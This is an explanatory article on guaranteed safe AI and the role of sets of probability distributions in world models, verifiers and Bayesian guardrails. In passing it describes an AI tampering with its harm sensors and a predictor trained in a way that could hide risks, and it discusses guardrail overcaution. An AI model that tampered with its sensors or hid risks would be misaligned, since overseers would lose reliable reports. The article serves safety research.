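# Imprecise probability in the world models of guaranteed safe AI (Dalrymple et al. 2024)

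## What the 2024 paper proposes and where sets of probabilities enter it

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which developers produce a quantitative safety guarantee for an AI system. The guarantee may be a proof or a bound on the probability of harm, and it holds relative to a mathematical model of the system's surroundings. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed the name and set out the framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, all known for warning about the risks of advanced AI. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers can miss failures and conditions in use drift away from those in the test.

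Imprecise probability has a long history in statistics, economics and engineering. It represents what someone knows with a set of probability distributions, so each event gets a range of probabilities instead of the single number that ordinary probability theory gives it. Dalrymple and colleagues allow such sets inside the mathematical model of the world, so that a safety bound can hold whichever distribution in the set is correct. They discuss the sets only briefly, and their formal definition leaves out some of what the sets need to work.

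### The three components

One of the paper's example applications is a household robot for people who need support at home. Suppose it carries a tray of hot drinks down a corridor while a resident walks about.

The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. For the household robot, Dalrymple and colleagues require that it navigate safely around people without harming them. A verifier cannot check for harm until someone defines it, so an appendix in the July 2024 revision of the paper proposes a definition, which they call just a starting point. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a default that the modeller sets beforehand, and if some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. For example, if the robot drives on and scalds the resident, and would have scalded nobody by stopping, then driving on was harmful.

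The world model describes how the robot's actions affect the corridor and the people in it. The verifier is an algorithm that proves, bounds or estimates how well the robot's policy (its rule for choosing the next action) meets the specification in the world model.

A verifier can check some guarantees without a world model. For example, "The software never commands a speed above half a metre per second" concerns only the robot's outputs, so the verifier can check it against the software alone. "The resident does not get scalded" also depends on the robot's surroundings, because the same motor command is harmless in an empty corridor and dangerous when somebody steps out of a doorway. To check this guarantee, the verifier needs a description of how the robot's commands could lead to a scald. In the paper's entry for the household robot, that description covers home layouts and constraints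 on the robot, but not the resident's movements. Dalrymple and colleagues concede elsewhere that it may not be possible to model people both accurately and interpretably.

Dalrymple et al. (2024) rank the options for each component by how much safety each would give if it worked. World models run from level 0 (none) through black-box simulators (1) and causal models that human experts have fully audited (3) to formally verified abstractions of physical law (4). At level 5 the developer drops the world model and proves that the specification holds in every possible world; the robot's speed limit is a modest example. Specifications run from 0 (none) to 7, a complete encoding of everything humans might want in all contexts. Verifiers run from 0 to 10, with ad hoc tests near the bottom. Methods at levels 6 and 7 would cover every case if they ran forever. Strong guarantees need level 8 or above,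 where the developer can tell even from a finite run how much remains unchecked. Level 9 gives a sound bound on the probability of failure.

### A coin with a bias between 0.4 and 0.6

To illustrate imprecise probability, suppose a coin lands heads with some probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and nobody knows more than that. Each probability in this range gives one distribution over heads and tails. Together these distributions form a credal set, which Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) define in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* as a closed, convex set of probability measures. "Closed" here means that the set includes the end points 0.4 and 0.6. "Convex" means that it also includes mixtures of its members. For example, choosing between a 0.4 coin and a 0.6 coin with even odds, then tossing the chosen coin once, gives heads with probability 0.5, which is also in the range.

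The upper probability of an event is the highest probability that any member of the set gives it. For heads that is 0.6, and the lower probability is 0.4. Tails has the same range, so the two upper probabilities add up to 1.2 and don't form a distribution. If "heads" stands for a collision, a safety engineer wants to keep the upper probability small. It bounds the real probability only if the right distribution is in the set, which Singh and colleagues give as the assumption behind the robust Bayesian reading of credal sets. If the coin's real probability of heads is 0.7, for example, the upper probability of 0.6 is too low.

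Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty to which no single probability is assigned. Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, picture it as a draw from an urn of balls marked "true" and "false", in unknown number and ratio. Their later paper, *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026), builds the idea into a small programming language. The language has a command for tossing a coin whose chance of heads is only known to lie between two bounds, such as 0.4 and 0.6. The command makes an urn-like choice between a coin with a 0.4 chance of heads and one with a 0.6 chance, then tosses the chosen coin. The probability of choosing either coin is unknown and can be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall chance of heads can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

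A Bayesian would spread credence over the coin's possible biases, perhaps evenly, and arrive at a probability of 0.5 for heads on the next toss. A coin that has come up heads half the time in a million tosses gets the same probability, but many people feel that the two cases differ. Liell-Cock and Staton cite Ellsberg's paradox, in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. Offered a bet on one colour, most people choose red. No single distribution fits a preference for red over each of the other colours, because green and blue would each need a probability below one third, yet their probabilities must add up to two thirds. A credal set that gives green anything from 0 to two thirds, and blue the rest of that two thirds, does fit if people judge each bet by its worst case.

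### The formal definition

Dalrymple and colleagues give their formal definition in an appendix (Appendix A in the May 2024 version, Appendix B in the July version). The definition starts from the set A of actions open to the system, the set S of states of the world and the set O of observations. For the robot, these might be motor commands, the positions of robot and resident, and camera images. The definition also uses two symbols that apply to any set X. Δ(X) is the set of all probability distributions over X, and 𝒫(X) is the set of all subsets of X.

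A policy π has the form

π : (O × A)* × O → Δ(A)

The star stands for a sequence of any length. The policy takes the whole history of observations and actions, plus the latest observation, and returns a distribution over the next action. S does not appear, because the robot has no direct access to the resident's true position and must act on its camera images.

A world model m has the form

m : S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S))

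O × S is the set of pairs of a next observation and a next state, and Δ(O × S) is the set of probability distributions over those pairs. The 𝒫 means that, for each current state and action, the model returns a set of these distributions, which may contain just one. Suppose the resident is standing in a doorway and the robot drives on. One modeller might use a single distribution, in which the resident steps out with probability 0.1. A more cautious modeller might include every distribution in which that probability is between 0.05 and 0.2.

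An ordinary probabilistic model, which returns one distribution p, is the special case of a model that returns the one-member set {p}, and the upper and lower probabilities of stepping out are then both 0.1. Dalrymple and colleagues note this in a footnote, where they also mention the credal set, but only as an example of what else a world model may return. Since 𝒫 covers all subsets, the set need not be closed or convex. It could even be empty, in which case any statement about "every distribution in the set" is vacuously true, so an implementer would have to rule out the empty set.

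A safety specification ψ takes a policy π and a world model m and gives a number from 0 to 1. A verifier V takes the same pair and returns a set of numbers in that range as its estimate of ψ(π, m). A guaranteed safe AI system is a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩ where the verifier's output lies in some permissible set, such as the numbers from 0.9 to 1. The definition does not fix that threshold. In the main text, the authors say that society would ideally settle its risk criteria by collective deliberation.

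### What the definition leaves open

The definition leaves open how ψ should combine the members of a set. Suppose the robot always drives on and stepping out always leads to a scald. Over the cautious modeller's range of 0.05 to 0.2, a specification that uses the worst member gives the robot a score of 0.8, one that uses the best member gives 0.95, and one that uses the midpoint gives 0.875. With a threshold of 0.9, the robot passes only under the best-member rule, though all three rules are legitimate functions from policies and world models to numbers between 0 and 1.

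The worst-case rule has to come from the paper's section on world models, where Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by nondeterminism, a set of possible behaviours without probabilities attached. In a footnote, they require the verifier to validate the specification for each behaviour in the set. The main text similarly calls for a world model that conservatively over-approximates the system's effects, if feasible. Applied to the appendix, this rule would require the upper probability of harm to be low enough, though Dalrymple and colleagues do not apply it there themselves.

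Dalrymple et al. also leave it unclear what the set contains. Their informal definition permits a single world model, a set of them or a distribution over them. Their formal definition has a single m that returns a separate set for every state and action, which can lead to a different result. Liell-Cock and Staton give an example in which a robot has two moves to cross a road, from the near side to the middle and from the middle to the far side. Each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. If the first and second moves each have a fixed chance of success, even an unknown one, the robot ends in the middle with probability at most 0.48. But if the world model allows the whole range again in every state, the second chance may depend on where the first move left the robot. The worst combination is a chance of 0.6 on the first move, then 0.6 if the robot has reached the middle and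 0.9 if it is still on the near side. The probability of ending in the middle is then 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.60.

The bound has gone up by a quarter even though the range is unchanged. Liell-Cock and Staton address this by naming each source of Knightian uncertainty, so that choices with the same name share one unknown distribution and choices with different names cannot depend on each other. Their 2024 paper proves that this gives bounds at least as tight as the usual way of composing convex sets. Dalrymple et al.'s definition has no such names, so a modeller who believes that the robot's wheels slip at some constant rate would have to write that rate into the state.

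Another footnote, on verifiers that run indefinitely, looks like a misprint. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a verifier that never stops and produces a sequence of increasingly accurate estimates. They add a time t and require that

V(π, m, t) ⊆ V(π, m, t′) whenever t ≤ t′

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right, so as printed the estimates can only grow. They should narrow as they improve. If the true score is 0.8, a verifier might begin with "0.7 to 0.95" and get to "0.78 to 0.82" after an hour. Under the printed condition, a verifier that begins with "0 to 1" can never give a narrower estimate.

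Reversing the symbol fixes the condition. If the sets shrink as the verifier runs, an estimate that lies wholly inside the permissible range stays there, so the developer can stop the verifier early and keep the guarantee. If the sets grow, a system could pass and later fail with no change to the system or the model. The verifier's sets are unrelated to imprecise probability because they reflect unfinished computation, whereas the world model's sets reflect ignorance about the world.

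### From May to July 2024

The formal definition, including its misprint, is the same in both versions, so sets of distributions were part of the framework from the start. In July, Dalrymple and colleagues added a statement that handling Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty together is a key challenge. They also added this point to the abstract, where "Knightian" is misprinted as "Knighting", and added citations to three bodies of work in the paragraph on nondeterminism.

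One is the 2024 paper by Liell-Cock and Staton, who in turn list the foundations of safe AI among the applications of imprecise probability. Another is Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), a theory of how an agent that is itself part of the physical world could reason about it. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, which the mathematics wiki nLab describes as a theory of reinforcement learning for cases where the true distribution may not be among those the learner considers. The basic objects of infra-Bayesianism generalise credal sets.

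The remaining citation is *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2012), by Halpern, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, and Leung. They give each distribution in the set a weight and update the weights by likelihood as data come in. Their decision rule uses regret, the amount by which an action falls short of the best action available. They multiply each action's expected regret under each distribution by that distribution's weight, then choose the action whose largest weighted regret is smallest. With a single distribution in the set, the rule reduces to maximising expected utility. This rule differs from keeping the upper probability of harm below a threshold, and an action can do well on one and badly on the other. If every option is dangerous, for example, the least bad has no regret but still fails the threshold. The July citations therefore do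 not settle how a specification should treat the members of a set.

Very little of the paper concerns credal sets. The term appears in a footnote to an appendix, and the only other relevant material is one power-set symbol in the type of the world model, the footnote on nondeterminism, and the July additions. None of the example applications, which range from code translation to stabilising the climate, uses a set of distributions. Dalrymple and colleagues prove no theorem about such sets and calculate no bound from one. By comparison, the paper gives Bayesian learning of world models a long paragraph with named algorithms.

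## The case for a Bayesian distribution over world models

Machine-learned models can be confidently wrong in situations unlike their training data, which is a serious fault in a world model that a verifier relies on. Dalrymple and colleagues write that Bayesian induction solves this problem in theory. A Bayesian learner spreads its credence over many theories of the world instead of settling on one, so its predictions become less certain wherever plausible theories disagree. Yoshua Bengio had made a longer case for this approach a few months earlier in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), where he argues that ordinary training tends to pick one hypothesis that fits the data and ignore others that fit equally well.

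More data may not distinguish between competing theories. Suppose the household robot's logs show that it hardly ever meets a resident in the corridor. Residents may hear the robot and keep out of its way, or they may usually be asleep when it drives. Both theories fit the logs, but they have different implications for whether the robot can safely drive at noon. Bengio points out that even infinite observational data can be consistent with several causal models.

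### Learning the posterior

The posterior is the credence that each theory T deserves after the data D:

P(T | D) ∝ P(T) × P(D | T)

P(D | T) is the probability theory T assigns to the data D. P(T) is the prior, the credence given to T before seeing any data. Bengio suggests making it proportional to 2 to the power −L, where L is the theory's length in bits when written as a computer program. Each extra bit halves the prior, so simpler theories start with higher credence.

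Nobody can calculate this exactly for a rich class of theories, because there are too many to sum over. Dalrymple and colleagues propose two approximations. The first uses generative flow networks, which are neural networks trained to produce objects with probability proportional to a score. If the objects are theories and the score is P(T) × P(D | T), a fully trained network samples theories from the posterior without summing the scores of all of them. The second is sequential Monte Carlo over probabilistic programs, which are programs that make random choices and so define a distribution. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate programs. After each observation, it gives more weight to the candidates that predicted it well and replaces poor candidates with copies or variants of good ones. Developers could also combine the two methods by having the network propose candidates and training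 it on those that survive.

Both approximations should improve with computation. A larger or longer-trained network should come closer to the true posterior, and sequential Monte Carlo converges as the number of samples grows. The system could even continue training during use, when it faces a difficult decision. Much of the appeal for safety is that a developer can get a better estimate of the risk by using more computation instead of running more trials in the world. However, computation only brings the estimate closer to the posterior, so it will not reveal what residents do at noon if the data contain no information about that.

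Bengio's main worry about the approximation is a missing mode, a theory that deserves high credence but gets almost none from the network. This is worse than a spurious theory, which can make the system too cautious, because the missing theory may be the only one that predicts the harm. Sampling from the network will not reveal the gap, because the network almost never produces the missing theory. Bengio therefore wants a second, more exploratory sampler to look for such theories. He also wants the system to consider every theory in the scientific literature, so that it would miss only theories that humans have missed too.

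### Why the average can mislead

Suppose two theories are left. One has 95% credence and puts the probability that an action causes harm at zero. The other has 5% credence and puts it at 50%. The credence-weighted average probability of harm is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, and the worst case is 50%.

The average is a fair price for a bet on harm, but it is not a bound on the real chance of harm. If the second theory is true, that chance is twenty times the average, and a guardrail with a limit of 5% would have let the action through. (A guardrail here is a check that blocks an action when its estimated risk is too high.)

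Bengio describes his rule as rejecting an action if any plausible theory predicts major harm. His formal test is weaker because it multiplies each theory's posterior by the chance of harm under that theory and compares the product with a threshold. For the second theory the product is 0.05 × 0.5, again 2.5%, so the test rejects the action only if the threshold is below 2.5%.

### The Bayesian oracle and its bounds

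Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a rule that does give a bound. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. If the committee instead adopts its members' highest risk estimate, that estimate can't be lower than the correct member's.

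In the mathematical version, the committee is a countable set of theories that includes the true theory T*, which has a prior above zero. Harm is a yes-or-no event, and each theory T assigns a probability h(T) to the proposed action causing it. The developer does not have to define harm formally, but something must generate data about it, and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues leave that to future work.

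Their first bound assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that no two theories are the same distribution. Let T′ be the theory with the largest product P(T | D) × h(T). After enough observations,

h(T*) ≤ h(T′)

The proof rests on a 1949 theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob, which implies that the posterior of the true theory converges to 1. Once T* has the highest posterior,

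P(T* | D) × h(T′) ≥ P(T′ | D) × h(T′) ≥ P(T* | D) × h(T*)

The first step holds because T* has the highest posterior, and the second because T′ has the largest product. Dividing by P(T* | D) gives the bound.

In the two-theory example, the products are 0 and 0.025, so T′ is the second theory and the bound is 50%. But if the leading theory gave a 3% chance of harm instead of none, its product would be 0.0285, and the rule would return 3% instead of 50%. That is safe only if the true theory is already the leading one, and the theorem does not specify how many observations it takes to get there.

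Independence is also unrealistic for an agent, because what the robot sees depends on where it drives, which depends on what it has learned. The second bound doesn't assume independence. Its proof relies on the fact that 1/P(T* | D) does not rise on average as data come in. By Jean Ville's inequality, the chance that such a quantity ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare it to a share that nobody can expect to profit from. The price of such a share has at most a one in ten chance of ever rising tenfold.) So for any small δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

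The guardrail can therefore ignore theories whose posterior is low enough. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and the theories above it. The resulting set is always finite. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is in the set at every moment and the largest h(T) in the set is an upper bound on the real chance of harm.

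Suppose the two theories began with equal priors and the developer wants 90% confidence. Then δ is 0.1 and α must be below 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The second theory has 5% of the posterior, so it stays in the set, and the bound is 50%.

This Bayesian method thus also takes the worst case over a set, which it selects using the posterior. Adding every mixture of the set's members would make it a credal set without changing the maximum, so the bound is an upper probability of harm.

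Taking the maximum also helps when data cannot distinguish two theories. Suppose that under one theory the harm signal indicates actual harm, and under another it indicates whatever the sensors record as harm. The theories make the same predictions until somebody tampers with the sensors, so no earlier observation can favour either. With a small enough α, both are very likely to stay in the set. If the first theory counts tampering itself as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering.

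Michael Cohen had used a similar device in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter 2020), which defines an agent that collects its most probable world models until they hold more than, say, 95% of its credence, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward across them. Because such an agent avoids anything new, it sometimes hands the decision to a mentor, such as a human. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will also, with high probability, never cause a kind of event that has not happened before, even if its designers never thought to prohibit it. The agent is an idealisation that nobody could run in full. Cohen and Hutter also cite an earlier experimental finding that extreme pessimism, which guards against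 the worst possible outcome of every action, does more harm than good.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit, a problem named after slot machines, with ten arms. Each arm has ten random yes-or-no features that the agent can see. A hidden string of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward, and each pull adds random noise. Each of the 1,024 possible strings is a theory, and the agent starts with equal credence in all of them. If a single reward exceeds a set level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. Episodes last at most 25 pulls, and the researchers ran 10,000 of them.

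Each guardrail blocks an arm when its estimate of the chance of an explosion exceeds a limit. One uses the posterior average, two use the bounds above, and a "cheating" one uses the hidden string. The average led to no deaths at low limits and to frequent deaths at higher ones. The set-based guardrail blocked almost everything when α was near 0, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, it blocked little and the agent often died. At values in between, it performed much like the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guardrail for independent data was about as strict as the set-based one with a low α. Even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths at a limit of 10%, because 25 pulls at that risk give a 93% chance of an explosion.

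The theorem covers only the cautious end of this range. Each string has a prior of 1/1,024, so a developer who wants 95% confidence needs α below about 0.00005. Above roughly 0.001, the theorem gives no guarantee. The set's maximum exceeded the true risk more often than the theorem requires, but at high α this happened mostly with the safer arms. When an arm had a 50% chance of exploding, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk.

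These results are discouraging because the case is so easy. The true theory is always on the list, and the list is short enough to check in full. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems, since a simple theory can fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict that harmless actions will cause harm. They suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour, as Cohen and Hutter did.

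### If no theory considered is true

The main objection concerns realizability, the assumption that the true theory is among those considered. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails. A coin is fair, but the learner considers only two theories, a 0.4 chance of heads and a 0.6 chance, with equal priors. As the flips continue, the posterior swings infinitely often between near-certainty in one wrong theory and near-certainty in the other.

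If heads stands for harm, the bound fails too. While both theories are in the set, the bound is their maximum, 0.6, which covers the true 0.5. But with α at 0.05, eight more tails than heads are enough to remove the 0.6 theory, and the bound drops to 0.4. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, the chance of an excess of tails at least that large is about one in four.

One response is to consider more theories. Bengio would allow computer programs of any size, expecting them to include a correct explanation, or at least the best that a human could conceive. Cohen and Hutter similarly use a class of computable models that they consider large enough to make it innocuous to assume that the class contains the true theory. But a larger class loosens the bound. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to write down, its prior is around 2 to the power −1,000, and α must be smaller still. The guardrail must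 then include theories with almost no support from the data, and some of them may well predict disaster whatever the robot does. In that case the bound is still true, but it is too loose to permit any useful action.

Another response is to stop requiring any one theory to cover everything. *Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*, an undated project poster by Burgess and Cohen, uses partial models, each of which specifies when it makes predictions. A weather model, for example, is active only when the next observation is about the weather. Burgess reports a proof that if the set includes one accurate partial model, the combined predictions converge to accuracy whenever that model is active. A harm bound like the one above also holds at those times, with probability 1 − δ.

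This is a much weaker assumption. The household robot would need an accurate model of spills and braking distances, but the model would not have to cover the resident's plans for the day. The guarantee lapses whenever the accurate model makes no prediction, so a developer still needs reason to believe that some accurate model covers the dangerous moments. Burgess had also not yet proved that the bound becomes tight as data accumulate, so the bound may have the same problem with overcaution. Infra-Bayesianism is another way to handle failures of realizability.

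### Scientist AI

Bengio's larger programme is Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes combining a world model that generates causal theories with an inference machine that answers questions by weighing those theories. The plan is to start by fine-tuning an existing frontier model into a guardrail that estimates bounds on worst-case scenarios, and in the longer term to train a new system from scratch to approximate the posterior.

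*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al. 2026) made the formal safety case. Its Predictor is a neural network that estimates the posterior probability of statements in natural language. The training data separate "someone wrote X" from "X is true", so that the Predictor learns to estimate whether claims are true instead of imitating the people who make them. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

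This guardrail uses a single posterior estimate rather than the maximum over theories, so in the two-theory example it would use 2.5% rather than 50%. A dangerous theory with 5% credence raises the estimate only in proportion to its credence. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues expect the posterior to reflect uncertainty about a hazard, and they advise a conservative threshold. The threshold's margin is meant to cover errors in estimating the posterior, not disagreement among the theories.

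Their main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor that systematically hides risks. It bounds the probability of this outcome by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous, before training, at any level of training error. The second is the most that training could multiply that share. They argue that both are small, since hiding a serious risk would take many coordinated errors and nothing in the training rewards those errors. They concede that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

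Realizability remains a formal requirement. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues defend it on the grounds that their causal models can use natural language, mathematics and code of any length, which should be enough to express every known scientific model. Their guarantee is relative to the posterior, not the true distribution, and they leave open whether the data contain enough information to identify the relevant hazards. LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, presents the result as showing that accuracy and safety reinforce each other, and plans to use the system as a guardrail for frontier AI. In the theorem, however, accuracy means closeness to the posterior, so a perfectly accurate Predictor could still approve a harmful action if the evidence were misleading.

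## The case for bounding the worst case over a set of world models

If the household robot's logs contain nothing about what residents do at noon, a Bayesian modeller must still assign a probability to each theory of their behaviour, so the estimated risk depends on the prior. The modeller could instead list what residents might do at noon without assigning probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for people and other highly complex systems, pointing out that a model of human behaviour that was both interpretable and very accurate would itself amount to artificial general intelligence.

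A list such as "the resident may stand still, step out or turn back" gives up accuracy, since it predicts very little, but an auditor can easily read and check it. Each item may itself involve chance, such as the resident stepping out with probability 0.1. The verifier must show that the specification holds for every item. Unlike a single distribution, which is wrong if any of its probabilities is off, the list is wrong only if it omits what the resident really does.

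The rest of the model can stay precise. Dalrymple and colleagues would use strong models for engineered parts such as sensors and weaker ones for social behaviour. They expect some ignorance even where the physics is fully known. For example, a molecule's toxicity depends on the state of human cells, which nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

### A person who may cross the robot's path

Suppose a person crosses the robot's path with a probability between 1% and 20% per trip, and the developer permits a collision risk of 0.5% per trip. A fast policy hits a crossing person 5% of the time, and a slow policy 1% of the time. The collision risk is the chance that someone crosses times the chance of hitting them, so it is highest when the chance of crossing is 20%.

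| Chance that a person crosses | Risk with the fast policy | Risk with the slow policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (a single estimate) | 0.25%, passes | 0.05%, passes |
| 0.01 to 0.2 | up to 1%, fails | up to 0.2%, passes |
| 0 to 1 | up to 5%, fails | up to 1%, fails |

A developer who uses the single estimate approves the fast policy. If the real crossing probability is 0.2, the robot runs at twice the permitted risk. With the range, the developer rejects the fast policy but can still run the robot at the lower speed. The modeller also doesn't need to know whether the crossing probability is 0.05 or 0.15, because the slow policy is acceptable for any value up to 0.5.

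The last row shows how a bound becomes vacuous. If the modeller knows nothing about how often people cross, the 1% bound for the slow policy is true, but it rules out both policies, and the robot stays in its dock. Better engineering could let the robot leave, because a policy that hits at most 0.5% of the people who cross will pass however often they cross. A worst-case guarantee therefore needs either some knowledge of how people behave or a robot safe enough not to need that knowledge.

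This method can be overcautious even when the range is informative. If the real probability is 0.05, the fast policy was acceptable and the slow trips waste time. The amount of time wasted depends on the width of the range.

### The ARIA programme thesis

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, makes a more technical case. The document is the thesis behind a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. In place of tests on a finite list of questions, Dalrymple would prefer a guarantee that covers an infinite family I of plausible initial conditions:

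for every C in I, P(unsafe outcome given C) ≤ p

C might be a floor plan and the residents' habits. The probability is over chance events once C is fixed, but C itself has no probability, so the bound must hold for the worst C in the family.

A Bayesian would put a distribution over C as well. Dalrymple replies that not every space of possibilities comes with a probability measure, or even a natural meaning for "uniform". This is a problem even for a single number such as the crossing probability. If a modeller spreads credence evenly from 0.01 to 0.2, the average is 0.105, and the fast policy narrowly fails with a risk of 0.53%. Another modeller with the same information might spread credence evenly over orders of magnitude, giving the range from 0.01 to 0.02 as much as the range from 0.1 to 0.2. The average is then about 0.063, and the fast policy passes with a risk of 0.32%.

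Dalrymple wants a single framework for both kinds of uncertainty, specifically a monad, which here is a rule for feeding the uncertain result of one step into the next. He notes that two groups had independently found almost the same one. Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli, who study the theory of programs, found theirs by combining probability, nondeterminism and programs that never finish. Kosoy and Appel found theirs through work on AI safety. Both groups use convex sets of distributions whose total probability may be less than 1, which leaves room for runs that never finish.

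The idea seems to go back to Dalrymple's earlier plan for safe AI, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which he published under his online name, davidad. In March 2024 he added a note that the ARIA thesis had largely superseded it. Commentators took infra-Bayesianism to be part of that plan. *Gaia Network* describes the plan as depending on AI that can convert current science into infra-Bayesian language, and *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* calls the lack of a prototype, such as an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", concerning.

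Two parts of the thesis make the worst-case requirement less restrictive. Its example specification limits the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing and the unknowns had resolved the same way. Without that condition, the worst case could include a resident who falls no matter what the robot does, and no policy would pass. Dalrymple also asks for a backup policy with stronger guarantees, which takes over when the verifier can't approve the faster policy. The household robot could then drive fast where the crossing probability is certainly below 0.1, perhaps at night, and slowly elsewhere.

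The verifier still has to find the worst case. One option in the thesis is an adversarial search over the unknowns. Dalrymple places this at level 7 of the verifier scale, just below the level that the 2024 paper requires for strong guarantees. A search that stops early returns the worst case it has found so far, so it may underestimate the risk, which a safety guarantee must never do.

### When the unknown can change at every step

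Suppose harm requires a person to step left and then right, and nobody knows the probability q of stepping left. If q is the same at both steps, the chance of harm is q × (1 − q), which is at most 1/4. But the formal definition in Dalrymple et al. lets the worst-case distribution differ at each step. The person can then be certain to step left first and certain to step right second, so the upper probability of harm is 1.

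The gap grows with the length of the sequence. If harm requires five such left-right pairs in a row, its probability is at most 1/1,024 with a fixed q, but can still reach 1 if q is chosen afresh at each step. For a machine fault that occurs at a constant rate, a bound of 1 is far too pessimistic. For a person it may be right, because somebody who steps left to let the robot pass may well step back again, and a fixed q can't represent this. The definition is therefore safe in both cases, but it rejects some good policies.

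Sets of distributions are also hard to combine in programs. Participants at the ARIA programme's first workshop, in December 2023, noted that the monads Dalrymple favoured are not commutative, so the order of two unrelated steps can affect the answer. They asked whether variable names could fix this. The named unknowns in Liell-Cock and Staton's 2024 paper fix it for probability and nondeterminism.

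Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*, illustrate the names with a program that tosses a fair coin. It returns red or green after heads and red or blue after tails, with unknown probabilities. If both choices have the same name, green and blue are always equally likely. If the names differ, red and green can each have probability one half while blue never appears. If programmers dropped the names but still required that order not matter, they would have to treat these two versions of the program as the same.

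Even with names, the bound for left-then-right is still 1 if each step has a different name, because the two probabilities can still be 1 and 0. Using one name twice in a row is ambiguous. The second step might copy the first, in which case left-then-right never happens, or it might be a new toss with the same bias, which gives a bound of 1/4. Liell-Cock and Staton therefore have the compiler reject such a program. A modeller can still get the 1/4 bound with a program that chooses a bias once, from a list that includes 0.5, and then tosses two ordinary coins with that bias.

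### Software that calculates the bounds

The 2026 language is a library of about 1,200 lines. It compiles each program to a binary decision diagram, a graph that branches on every coin toss. Ordinary coins have a known weight on each branch, but unknown coins have blank weights, and Liell-Cock and Staton offer three ways to fill them in.

- Exact enumeration sets every unknown to 0 or 1 in all possible combinations and takes the lowest and highest results. With k unknowns there are 2 to the power k combinations, and finding tight bounds is a provably hard problem in general.
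- Gradient search adjusts the unknowns step by step towards a worse (or better) result. It is much faster with many unknowns, but it can settle on something short of the true worst case.
- Interval arithmetic gives every unknown the whole range from 0 to 1 and needs one pass. The result always contains the true bounds but may be much wider.

In the red, green and blue program, suppose that green scores 10, blue −10 and red 0. If the choices share a name, the expected score is 0 whatever the unknown probability is. Interval arithmetic does not track the link between green and blue, so it returns a range from −5 to 5. This is a safe error, but it could make a verifier reject a good policy.

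Even the largest problems in the paper are tiny. Liell-Cock and Staton timed the methods on versions of Ellsberg's urn with 2 to 15 colours, which have at most 13 unknowns and 8,192 combinations. Gradient search stayed accurate only up to nine colours.

One of Liell-Cock and Staton's printed results also looks wrong. In their example, a robot has two moves to cross a road. On each move it goes forward with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and if it doesn't, it goes back with a probability between 0 and 0.2. Reaching the far side scores 10, ending in the middle scores −10, and ending at the start scores 0. They report that gradient search found a worst expected score of 4.5. For these probabilities, the worst expected score is −2.5, when the robot goes forward with probability 0.5 on both moves and never goes back, and even the best is about 3.5. They may have run the search with different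 probabilities, since they call these one possible choice. They could easily have checked the result by enumerating the 16 combinations of endpoint probabilities.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Calculating a bound is easier than learning which set of distributions to use. Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for learners whose world is too complex to model in full, for instance because it contains other agents like themselves. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a partial description, such as "a resident steps out at noon at most one time in ten", and it corresponds to the set of all worlds that fit that description. The learner judges each policy by its expected result in the worst of those worlds.

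Like Burgess and Cohen's partial models, such hypotheses weaken the assumption of realizability, because a useful hypothesis only has to be correct about what it specifies. The fair coin that keeps a Bayesian switching between 0.4 and 0.6 fits the hypothesis that the probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, and further tosses give no reason to abandon it.

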